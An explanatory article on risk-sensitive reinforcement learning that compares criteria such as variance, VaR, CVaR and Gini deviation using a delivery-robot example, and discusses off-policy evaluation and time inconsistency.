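# Risk-sensitive criteria in reinforcement learning and their off-policy evaluation

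## Why the average return can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The usual aim is to find the way of acting with the highest expected, or average, total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning instead considers the whole spread of possible totals, so a small chance of a terrible result can outweigh a slightly better average. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one way of acting would perform from records made while another was in use. An engineer needs both to estimate how dangerous a new controller is before switching it on.

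### States, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a next state. The reward and next state may both be random. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one complete run, such as one game or one delivery. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

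The return is the total reward of one episode,

$$Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t ,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. Since chance enters at every step, the same policy can earn a different return each time it runs. Usage varies on this point. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "return" for the expected total, whereas here the word always means the random total of a single episode.

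Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. The "fast" policy cuts past a staircase and returns 10 on a clean trip (probability 0.90), 6 when the robot is delayed (0.08) and −50 when it falls (0.02). The "slow" policy goes around by the corridor and returns 8 or 7 with equal probability. These probabilities make up each policy's return distribution, which can also be written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x)$, the probability of a return of $x$ or less.

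| Policy | Return $x$ | Probability | $F(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | −50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| fast | 6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| fast | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| slow | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| slow | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The $q$-quantile is the lowest return at which the CDF reaches $q$, or $F^{-1}(q) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge q\}$. For "fast", the 1% quantile is −50, the 5% quantile is 6 and the median is 10. For "slow", all three are 7. The quantiles of "fast" are higher than those of "slow" above the 10% level and lower at or below it.

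An agent can learn this whole distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built on an equation that describes it step by step:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A') .$$

The sign $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, so the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is distributed like the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action. Taking the expectation of both sides gives Bellman's equation, on which most of reinforcement learning is based. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional equation converges to the true return distribution. They also trained a deep network this way on Atari games and got considerably better scores than its predecessor, which learned only the mean. Their agent still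 chose the action with the highest mean, so it was not risk-averse even though the distribution it learned contained information about risk.

### What the mean does with a rare disaster

The mean return of "fast" is 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × (−50) = 8.48, and the mean return of "slow" is 7.5, so training on the mean picks "fast". A fall might wreck the robot, but it contributes only −1 to the mean because its probability is 0.02. The return from a fall would have to be −99, almost twice as bad, for the two means to be equal.

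Over a thousand deliveries, "fast" would collect about 8,480 points, compared with 7,500 for the alternative. That is a fair reason to prefer it if the −50 penalty correctly reflects how bad a fall is and the robot lasts for all thousand deliveries. If the robot breaks on its thirtieth trip, it collects no more points. García and Fernández make the same point about a profit-maximising firm, which may sensibly accept lower expected profits to avoid bankruptcy.

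Many safe reinforcement learning methods count costs separately from rewards and require the expected cost of an episode to stay below a limit. Expected cost is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such a limit treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. For example, a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and a cost of 1 in every episode both average 1 per episode.

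Sampling makes the problem worse, because in practice the mean has to be estimated from test runs. Thirty test episodes of "fast" would contain no fall about 55% of the time, and their average return would then be near 9.7.

*VESPA* (2026) supplies a case with real controllers. The task was CartPole, a standard exercise in which the controller pushes a cart to and fro to keep a pole balanced on it, with a maximum return of 500. Out of 53 trained decision trees and tree ensembles, the researchers took six that had averaged at least 490 over 30 episodes. They then ran a verifier that tries to prove a policy safe. It could not verify any of the six as safe over 200 steps. For one of them, only 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to an unsafe run. A test of 1,000 episodes would come across one of those with a probability of roughly 1 in 8,000. (A failure that rare would barely move most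 risk criteria either, so the case tells more against testing by sampling than against the mean in particular.)

Less extreme failures also take many samples to find. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model workflow that answers correctly on most runs but occasionally makes a severe numerical error. Complete runs seldom reach the step where such an error starts, so most of the testing covers parts of the task where little goes wrong. A tester who can restart a simulator from a chosen state can instead sample most heavily where uncertainty most affects the estimate of the worst outcomes. On small benchmark problems, this method needed two to four times fewer samples than complete runs to reach the same accuracy.

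### Chance and ignorance

A return can be uncertain for two reasons. Outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation that would remain even if one knew the environment perfectly. Uncertainty from limited data, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about what the environment is like. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Flipping the coin reduces doubt about its bias but doesn't make the next flip less random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses the video game Tetris as an example, where the shape of the next piece is outcome randomness. A designer who does not yet know which game the agent will play faces epistemic uncertainty.

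The return distribution describes only the randomness in outcomes, as Bellemare and colleagues pointed out. Their name for it, "value distribution", has since caused some confusion. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) preferred "return distribution" as the more correct term. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "value distribution" to mean the spread of expected returns that remain plausible when the agent has limited knowledge of its environment.

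The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the robot's engineers know that "fast" falls on 2% of trips, further testing will not make it safer, and they must change the policy or accept the falls. If they have watched a hundred trips without a fall (which would happen about 13% of the time), they may believe that the staircase is harmless, and more data would correct that belief. An agent that doesn't distinguish the two cases may keep testing a danger it already understands, or settle for a policy that looks steady only because it has hardly been tried.

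A policy built from data is subject to randomness in both the sample used to build it and the later outcome. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) measures the risk over both together. This combined risk can go up even if the method picks the least risky action for every sample it might have drawn, because a different sample would have led to a different action.

### Judging one policy from another's records

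Suppose the robot has run "slow" on the corridor route for a year and its owner is considering "fast". The most direct test is to run "fast" and count the falls, but the robot would fall on about one trip in fifty. The alternative is to use the states, actions and rewards that the robot logged over the year. The behaviour policy is the one that generated the log, here "slow", and the target policy is the one to be evaluated, here "fast". Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's performance from the behaviour policy's log.

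Averaging the logged returns would estimate the return of "slow", the policy that produced the log. An estimator has to correct for the difference between the policies, most often with importance weights, which count each logged episode in proportion to how likely the target policy was to produce it relative to "slow". This correction fails if the robot never went near the staircase, because weighting cannot recover events that the log does not contain. The problem is especially serious when disasters are rare. A careful owner runs a cautious behaviour policy, and the log of such a policy contains the least information about how a bolder policy fails.

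### How the subject entered AI safety

Researchers distrusted the mean long before deep learning. In an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, and that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving out a term that both share. In the worst case, the first returns 44 and the second still returns 310. A learner that maximises the mean chooses the first policy, even though its expected return is only 1 point higher and its worst-case return is 266 points lower.

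By 2015 there was enough of this work for García and Fernández to divide it into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first group contained worst-case criteria, criteria that trade the mean against variance or another measure of risk, constraints on what a policy may do, and a few measures borrowed from finance. The results were modest. An algorithm that optimised conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, had proved effective only on a problem with 14 states. In one test, worst-case learning was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Relatively few of the surveyed methods handled problems where both the states and the actions were continuous or very numerous.

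The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the topic into AI safety research. It listed safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. A learning agent must try actions whose consequences it does not understand, and outside a video game some of those actions can destroy it or do irreversible damage. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but they cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong in running a power grid.

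"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes three risk-sensitive objectives: optimising worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, and penalising variance. It cites a 2015 survey for the details. It reports that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks, but suggests that some should work with them. It also cites two lines of work that could strengthen the approach: estimating how uncertain a deep network's value estimates are, and using off-policy estimation to make policy updates that are good with high probability.

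Classifying all this under exploration was slightly awkward, because García and Fernández had found that most methods that change the criterion are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, and that many repeatedly enter dangerous situations before they can estimate the risk well. A criterion that penalises falls is of little use to a robot that has not yet learned where it can fall. The two additions partly address this problem, since one would let an agent be cautious about what it has not tried and the other would let it learn from somebody else's experience.

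Later work covered deep networks. Eckel and colleagues benchmarked a neural-network method that limits the CVaR of costs. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) built an agent that combines DQN, the deep-learning algorithm used in much of the Atari work, with methods for optimising the return distribution, including its CVaR. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented a way to split the variance of a deep network's predicted returns into a part due to chance and a part due to limited data.

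## How each criterion scores the same outcomes

A risk criterion turns a return distribution into one number so that an engineer can rank policies. The mean is the simplest criterion, and it ranks "fast" (8.48) above "slow" (7.5). Most of the alternatives come from finance and operations research, where writers often count losses or costs instead of gains. For example, Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, minimise costs and use an α near 1, so their CVaR at level 0.95 covers the same outcomes as a 5% CVaR here. The formulas here apply to returns, and α is the fraction of worst outcomes.

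### Six criteria and two policies

The worst case is the lowest possible return. The probability of a negative return is the chance of ending below a threshold, here zero. The mean-variance criterion is the mean return minus λ times the variance, where λ is a chosen constant and the variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean.

The exponential criterion applies the utility function $-e^{\beta z}$, with β negative, to each return z. This utility drops more steeply as returns get worse. The criterion averages the utilities and converts the average back into points. The resulting score is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return with the same utility as the gamble. VaR is the α-quantile of the returns, and CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to α.

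| Criterion | Formula | "fast" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $E[Z]$ | 8.48 | 7.5 |
| Worst case | $\min Z$ | −50 | 7 |
| Probability of a negative return (lower is better) | $P(Z<0)$ | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | $E[Z]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ | 1.38 | 7.475 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta Z}]$ | about −12.1 | 7.49 |
| 5% VaR | $F^{-1}(\alpha)$ | 6 | 7 |
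| 5% CVaR | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F^{-1}(u)\,du$ | −16.4 | 7 |

Every criterion except the mean ranks "slow" higher, but for different reasons. The worst case doesn't depend on probability, so "fast" would still score −50 if it fell once in a billion trips. The probability of a negative return would still be 0.02 if a fall gave a return of −1 instead of −50, because it doesn't measure severity.

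The variance of "fast" is 70.97. The fall alone contributes 68.4 of that, because it lies 58.48 points below the mean and variance squares that distance. The fall also dominates the exponential score, contributing 2.97 to the average of $e^{-0.1Z}$, which is 3.34.

The exponential criterion approaches two others in the table as its coefficient β changes. Its limit is the mean as β approaches zero and the worst case as β goes to minus infinity (Föllmer and Weber, 2015, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). For "fast", it gives 8.05 at β = −0.01, still above the 7.50 of "slow", and −46.1 at β = −1.

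Prashanth and Fu point out that for small β the criterion is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. This approximation gives the correct value for "slow", 7.49. For "fast" it gives 4.93 instead of −12.1, because it leaves out the terms that reflect a rare, extreme loss.

### Why VaR misses the fall

The 5% VaR of "fast" is 6, the return of a delayed trip, because the CDF is only 0.02 at −50 and first passes 0.05 at 6. It would still be 6 if a fall returned −5,000. Föllmer and Weber describe such losses as hidden behind the threshold.

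VaR ranks "slow" higher in the table because a delayed trip returns 6 and the worst "slow" trip returns 7, not because of the fall. If delayed trips returned 7.5, VaR would rank "fast" higher. If α were 2% or less, the fall would affect VaR, but a disaster rarer than α still would not.

CVaR averages over the whole tail, which here is the worst 5% of outcomes. Falls make up 2 of those 5 percentage points and delayed trips make up the other 3, so the score is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 6 = −16.4. With a fall at −5,000 instead of −50, the score would be −1,996.4.

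In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) assume that returns vary continuously and define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below VaR. This common shortcut gives the wrong 5% CVaR for "fast" because it includes every delayed trip, not just the share that belongs to the worst 5%. It yields −5.2, which is the 10% CVaR. In general, CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it, as Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) note in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*.

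The difference matters in practice because the CDF of any finite set of test runs rises in steps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) worked out the theory for such cases in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

### How variance counts good surprises

A third policy, "lucky", returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. Its worst trip is as good as the best trip of "slow", so nobody who wants a higher return could prefer "slow". But with λ = 0.1, the mean-variance score is only 1.98 for "lucky" and 7.475 for "slow", because "lucky" has a variance of 92.16 and a mean of just 11.2. "Lucky" scores 8 under the worst-case, VaR and CVaR criteria, and 9.01 under the exponential criterion.

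The fault is that variance squares the distance from the mean in both directions. Take a policy that always returns 8 and add a bonus $J$ that arrives with probability $p$. The mean-variance score changes by

$$pJ-\lambda p(1-p)J^2 ,$$

which is negative once $J$ exceeds $1/(\lambda(1-p))$. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, any bonus above about 11 points makes the policy look worse. A smaller weight postpones the trouble. At λ = 0.02 the three policies come out in a sensible order ("lucky" 9.36, "slow" 7.50, "fast" 7.06), but a bonus above about 56 points would again lower the score.

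Variance can also penalize a risky policy too little. Tamar and colleagues remark that mean-variance is known to underestimate rare catastrophes. A policy that returns either 0.06 or 16.90 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as "fast", up to rounding, so the two score alike for every λ. Yet "fast" sometimes wrecks the robot, while the other policy never has a negative return. The 5% CVaR is −16.4 for "fast" and 0.06 for the other policy.

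A third difficulty is that the ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. If the owner divides every return by ten, the mean shrinks tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. With λ still at 0.1, "fast" scores 0.777 and "slow" 0.750, so the preference reverses although nothing about the robot has changed. The preference also reverses under the exponential criterion with β = −0.1, where "fast" scores 0.805 and "slow" 0.750. CVaR only shrinks tenfold, to −1.64 for "fast" and 0.7 for "slow", so "slow" still scores higher.

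### Gini deviation as a replacement

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed keeping the form of the mean-variance rule and replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent runs of the same policy:

$$D(Z)=\tfrac12 E\,\lvert Z_1-Z_2\rvert .$$

Variance has the same form as Gini deviation, but with the gap squared. Gini deviation is 1.46 for "fast", 0.25 for "slow" and 2.88 for "lucky". Subtracting it from the mean with λ = 1 gives 7.02, 7.25 and 8.32, which sensibly ranks "lucky" first, "slow" second and "fast" third.

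Dropping the square mends the problem with units, since dividing all returns by ten now divides the whole score by ten. It also reduces the weight of large wins. How far it does so depends on λ, as a second formula makes clear. Luo and colleagues write $D$ as an integral over quantiles, from which it follows that

$$E[Z]-\lambda D(Z)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\bigl[1-\lambda(2u-1)\bigr]\,du .$$

The bracketed term is the weight on each quantile. With λ = 1, it falls steadily from 2 for the worst outcome to 0 for the best. With λ above 1, the weight is negative for the best outcomes, so improving them once again lowers the score. In one of their experiments, the researchers chose λ = 1.2, which gives the best twelfth of outcomes negative weight. "Lucky" then scores 7.74, less than a policy that always returned 8 would score.

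Mean-Gini multiplies the weight of the worst outcomes by at most 1 + λ. With λ = 1, it counts a 2% chance of a fall as just under 4%, while 5% CVaR multiplies that chance by 20. Mean-Gini is therefore only mildly risk-averse. It would do little for an owner who mainly worries about rare falls, because it scores "slow" only 0.23 points above "fast".

The experiments tested learning in a small maze. Every step gave a reward of −1, except that one cell on the direct route gave −15, −1 or 13 at random, which also averages −1. A cautious agent should take the other route. The researchers then raised the reward at the goal from 20 to 40. The variance of the safe route's return stayed at zero, but the agents that used variance as their risk measure did worse because their updates contain the squared return. The mean-Gini agent could still learn the safe route.

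In a simulated moon landing with a noisy bonus on the right, an agent trained with mean-Gini learned to land more often on the left, and its return was comparable to an ordinary agent's. None of the agents trained with variance methods learned to land reliably. Mean-Gini training needs a lot of data because each update requires a batch of complete episodes.

(One inequality in the paper needs a correction. It states that variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but for "slow" both equal 0.25. The inequality holds for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.)

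### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, approached the matter from the other end. They set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and called any measure that has them all coherent. Restated for a score $S$ where higher is better, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy never returns less than another in any circumstances, it does not score lower.
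- **Translation.** Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- **Pooling.** The score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores, $S(X+Y)\ge S(X)+S(Y)$. (The usual name is subadditivity, because the inequality points the other way for losses.)

| Criterion | Monotonicity | Translation | Scaling | Pooling |
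|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of a negative return, sign reversed | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-Gini, λ up to 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-Gini, λ above 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |

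Föllmer and Weber treat a risk measure as the amount of money a bank must add to a position before its supervisor will accept it. Similarly, by the translation property, "fast" would need 16.4 extra points on every trip to bring its 5% CVaR up to zero.

Adding up the VaRs of separate returns can understate the risk of their combined return. If three robots run "fast" independently, each has a 5% VaR of 6, for a total of 18. But the chance that at least one falls is 5.9%, just over the 5% threshold, so the 5% VaR of their combined return is −30. The robots' separate CVaRs add up to −49.2, while the fleet's CVaR is about −32.2, so the sum is a safe underestimate.

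For a single robot, monotonicity is the hardest property to give up, because without it a criterion can give a worse score to a policy that is better in every respect. Scaling is more open to dispute, because it implies that a loss a hundred times larger is exactly a hundred times worse. Föllmer and Weber call the corresponding rule for banks questionable, since an acceptable position would remain acceptable at any size.

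They prefer a weaker requirement, convexity, under which the risk of a blend of two positions is never worse than the average of their risks. The exponential criterion meets this requirement, and it is also convenient because the scores of independent robots add up.

Luo and colleagues describe Gini deviation as a "coherent measure of variability", where "coherent" refers to a different list of properties than it does for risk measures. A measure of variability must be zero for any constant return and must stay the same when every return shifts by a constant, so it cannot have the translation property. Gini deviation becomes a risk criterion only when it is combined with the mean.

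### Weighted averages of quantiles

The mean, CVaR and mean-Gini all have the form

$$S(Z)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du ,$$

where the weights φ add up to 1. The mean has φ = 1 throughout. CVaR has φ = 1/α on the worst α fraction and zero elsewhere. If φ is never negative and never increases from worse outcomes to better ones, $S$ is a spectral risk measure, and every spectral measure is coherent. VaR puts all its weight on the single quantile at α and none on anything worse, which breaks the second condition.

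A spectral measure can express finer preferences than CVaR, which weights all outcomes in the tail equally. A policy whose worst 5% of trips all returned −16.4 would have the same 5% CVaR as "fast", though some owners would much rather avoid the −50 that "fast" can return. A spectral measure whose weights keep rising towards the worst outcomes would give the two policies different scores.

A spectral measure can also give some weight to ordinary trips. For example, half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR scores "fast" at −3.96, "slow" at 7.25 and "lucky" at 9.6. Föllmer and Weber explain that every spectral measure is a blend of CVaRs at different levels, with the mean being the CVaR at α = 1.

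Distortion measures express the same idea through probabilities. An increasing function $g$, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$, replaces the probability $u$ of the worst outcomes with $g(u)$, and the score is the mean under the altered probabilities. The slope of $g$, where it exists, is φ. The measure is coherent when $g$ is concave, meaning its slope never increases. If the slope is also bounded, small errors in the CDF cause only small errors in the score, which helps when only previously collected data are available.

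In one example from Föllmer and Weber, $g(u)=1-(1-u)^n$, and the score is the expected result of the worst of $n$ independent runs. For $n=2$ this equals mean-Gini with λ = 1, so "fast" scores 7.02. For $n=10$ the probability assigned to a fall rises from 2% to 18%, and "fast" scores −2.85.

Cumulative prospect theory also alters probabilities, but to model how people judge gambles. It measures gains and losses from a reference point and exaggerates small probabilities of either. With a weight function that Prashanth and Fu plot, a 2% chance of a fall counts as about 6%. A small chance of a prize is exaggerated in the same way, so the rule can favour long shots as well as avoid rare disasters. It is not a coherent risk measure, and it is better suited to predicting or imitating human choices than to limiting damage.

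### A formula for computing CVaR

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the quantile first and then averaging below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to do both at once. For returns, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}E\bigl[(\eta-Z)^+\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The number η is a trial threshold. The formula credits the policy with η points and then charges 1/α points for every point by which the return falls short of η, on average.

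For "fast" at α = 0.05 each point of shortfall costs 20, and the values for a few thresholds are:

| η | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | −50 |
| 0 | 0.02 × 50 = 1.00 | −20 |
| 6 | 0.02 × 56 = 1.12 | −16.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 × 60 + 0.08 × 4 = 1.52 | −20.4 |

The maximum is −16.4, as before, and it occurs at η = 6, which is the VaR. It occurs there because raising η by one point adds 1 to the objective and subtracts $F(\eta)/\alpha$, so the objective increases until the CDF reaches α. The objective rises by 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6 per point between −50 and 6, then falls by 1 per point between 6 and 10.

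The expression is convenient to optimise because it contains an ordinary expectation, so one can search for the best policy and the best η together without sorting outcomes at every step. The training algorithms still have to get a gradient, which is difficult because the policy determines which outcomes occur.

### Risk as the objective or as a constraint

An owner can put any of these criteria to two uses. One is to maximise it. The other is to maximise the mean and require the criterion to stay within a limit, for example

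$$\max\; E[Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z)\ge b .$$

Suppose the robot has only the first two policies, "slow" and "fast". With $b=0$, "fast" fails the constraint, so the solution is "slow". With $b=-20$, "fast" meets the constraint and is the solution because it has the higher mean. With $b=9$, "slow" and "fast" both fail, as would "lucky", so the problem has no solution until someone relaxes the limit or finds a policy that meets it.

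Maximising CVaR alone ignores returns outside the tail, so it can reject a policy with a much higher mean. For example, a policy that always returns 7.1 has a 5% CVaR of 7.1, while one that returns 7 on 5% of trips and 100 on the rest has a 5% CVaR of 7, so maximising CVaR selects the first. Maximising the mean with a CVaR constraint at $b=5$ would select the second, since both policies satisfy the constraint. Maximising a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR would usually select the second too.

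*Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) lists four forms of mean-variance criterion: maximise the mean under a limit on variance, minimise variance under a floor on the mean, subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, or maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. The Sharpe ratio is 1.01 for "fast", 15 for "slow" and 1.17 for "lucky", so it also penalises good surprises.

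The constrained and weighted versions are closely related in practice, because the usual algorithm for a constraint adds the risk term to the objective with an adjustable weight. Prashanth and Fu describe a scheme in which the owner sets the risk limit and the algorithm searches for the weight, raising it while the estimated risk is over the limit and lowering it towards zero while the risk is under it.

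### Whether a large penalty would do

One objection to risk-sensitive criteria is that they are unnecessary if the reward reflects how bad a fall is. If the reward for a fall is −500 instead of −50, the mean of "fast" drops to −0.52 and ordinary training picks "slow".

Föllmer and Weber recount that anyone whose preferences satisfy the classical axioms of rational choice behaves as if maximising the average of some utility function. Such a person can always express caution as the mean of a transformed return, as the exponential criterion does. A fall is a single event that a sensor can detect, so a penalty for falling may well be the simplest solution.

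Penalizing a bad outcome through the reward is harder when the outcome is the total of many steps. If forty small delays ruin a day, there is no single step where the designer could attach the penalty. The designer has to transform the return of the whole episode instead, which amounts to using a risk criterion.

The right size of penalty is also hard to know in advance. The mean favours "slow" only once a fall costs more than 99 points. If falls were ten times rarer, with clean trips in place of the falls avoided and as many delays as before, that figure would be 1,080. A designer who has not yet measured how often the robot falls cannot tell which to use. (The sceptic can fairly answer that rarer falls should worry the owner less. By CVaR they do: the 5% score of "fast" would rise from −16.4 to 3.76, still below 7.)

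For a fixed η, the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR is the mean of a penalised return, with a penalty of 20 points for each point of shortfall below η. But the right η is 6 for "fast" and 7 for "slow", so no single penalty schedule fixed beforehand reproduces the CVaR of every policy.

Setting a very large penalty for safety can make the robot too cautious to leave its dock. Suppose "slow" also had one chance in a thousand of a fall, and the designer set the penalty at 10,000. The mean of "slow" would be about −2.5, so a robot maximizing the mean would stay in its dock if doing so returned zero. With the original −50, the 5% CVaR of this riskier "slow" is 5.86, so a robot maximizing CVaR would go out.

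Luo and colleagues observed something similar in their maze. One method they tested builds a variance penalty into each step's reward. Early in training, this turned a goal reward of 20 into about −61. The agent still went to the goal, because wandering until time ran out scored about −95. A goal reward of 40 became about −281, and the best policy under the altered rewards was to avoid the goal.

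This is only indirect evidence against the sceptic, because the penalty was on variance, and a penalty on falls alone would leave the delivery reward intact. It does show that a penalty meant to discourage risk can also deter the agent from doing the task.

### Who chooses, and what caution costs

No theorem determines α, β or λ. Prashanth and Fu decline to recommend a formulation and say that the better one depends on the problem and on who is solving it. In banking and insurance, regulators make part of the choice by deciding which positions are acceptable. The Swiss Solvency Test, for instance, uses CVaR.

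In reinforcement learning research, the choice often falls to whoever tunes the algorithm. Luo and colleagues tried a few values of λ on each task and settled on 1.2 for the maze, 0.6 for the moon landing and 1.0 for balancing a pole. Trying several values works in a benchmark with a known safe route, but the owner of a delivery robot has no such route to check the results against. The people on the staircase, who would bear part of the harm if the robot fell, have no say in the tuning.

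A limit is usually easier to discuss than a weight. Prashanth and Fu make this point about β, which means little to most people, whereas a commuter can argue about a rule that 99% of commutes must take less than an hour. It also helps to check how much the decision depends on the exact number. "Slow" beats "fast" under CVaR for every α below 0.51, under mean-variance for any λ above 0.014, and under the exponential criterion for any β below about −0.019. An owner who is at all worried about the worst trips can therefore choose "slow" without settling on an exact α.

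Choosing "slow" gives up 0.98 points per trip and avoids about one fall in every fifty trips. This is a loss of 49 points for each fall avoided, in addition to the 50 points that the reward function already subtracts for a fall. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fall does, such as breaking the robot or injuring a passer-by.

Some caution has no benefit. An owner who used the mean-variance rule with λ = 0.1 would choose "slow" over "lucky", losing 3.7 points per trip and preventing no harm. An owner who judged each route by its worst case would keep the robot in its dock whenever every route had some chance of a fall, however small.

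A very small α also makes the score harder to measure. Tamar and colleagues point out that a CVaR estimate effectively averages over only the worst α fraction of the samples. Out of a thousand test trips, that is fifty at α = 5% and ten at α = 1%.

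## Why risk does not break up neatly over time

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for the average return but fails for CVaR and variance, because under those criteria the best action at a late step can depend on what happened earlier, and even on what might have happened instead. Several remedies exist, but they either enlarge the problem or change the criterion.

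### How an average splits into steps

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy π afterwards. Bellman's equation relates it to the next step:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=E\bigl[R+\gamma\,Q^\pi(S',\pi(S'))\bigr].$$

It holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average over all episodes is the average of the averages within each branch. For the best policy, the equation uses the best next action:

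$$Q^*(s,a)=E\bigl[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(S',a')\bigr].$$

Here the agent can choose the best action in $S'$ without knowing how it got there. Rewards it has already collected add the same constant to every option, and its choice cannot affect branches it did not enter. It can therefore plan backwards from the end of the episode, and the action it planned for each state is still the best one when it gets there.

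### A plan that the agent would revise

Suppose half of all episodes end immediately with a return of −10. The rest reach a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −1 or 20 with equal probability. The owner scores policies by CVaR at α = 0.75, the average return over the worst three quarters of outcomes.

| 75% CVaR | Sure 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, planned from the start | −6.67 | −7.0 |
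| Remainder, reconsidered at the choice | 0 | 6 |

When the agent plans from the start, the episodes that end at −10 make up 50 of the 75 percentage points. The other 25 come from the worse half of the episodes that reach the choice. If the agent gambles, that half returns −1, so the score is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.75 = −7.0. If it takes the sure 0, the score is −5 / 0.75 = −6.67.

An agent that reapplies the 75% rule when it reaches the choice gets a different answer. The worst three quarters of the gamble's outcomes now include all the −1s and half the 20s, and together these average 6. This reversal, called time inconsistency, leads the agent to abandon its plan, and its episodes as a whole score −7.0.

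The agent used the wrong CVaR level at the choice. Only half of the outcomes there belong to the worst 75% of episodes, so it should have used 50% CVaR, which is −1 for the gamble and 0 for the sure option.

If the owner cares about the score over a thousand episodes, the agent should keep to the plan, because about five hundred of those episodes will end at −10 and the score includes them all. An agent that runs only once has some reason to change its mind after avoiding the −10, since the gamble is worth 9.5 on average.

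### Variance, and why it is hard

Variance splits into two parts. If $S_1$ is the state after the first step, and for simplicity that step pays nothing, then with no discounting

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid S_1)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Z\mid S_1]\bigr).$$

The second term measures how far apart the branch averages are. An agent can shrink it by making a good branch worse.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second step the agent can take or decline another 1. An agent that takes the second payment only when the first step paid 0 always ends with a total of 1, so its variance is zero. Always taking the second payment gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Under the mean-variance criterion with λ above 2, the agent therefore does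 better by declining the second payment when the first step paid 1.

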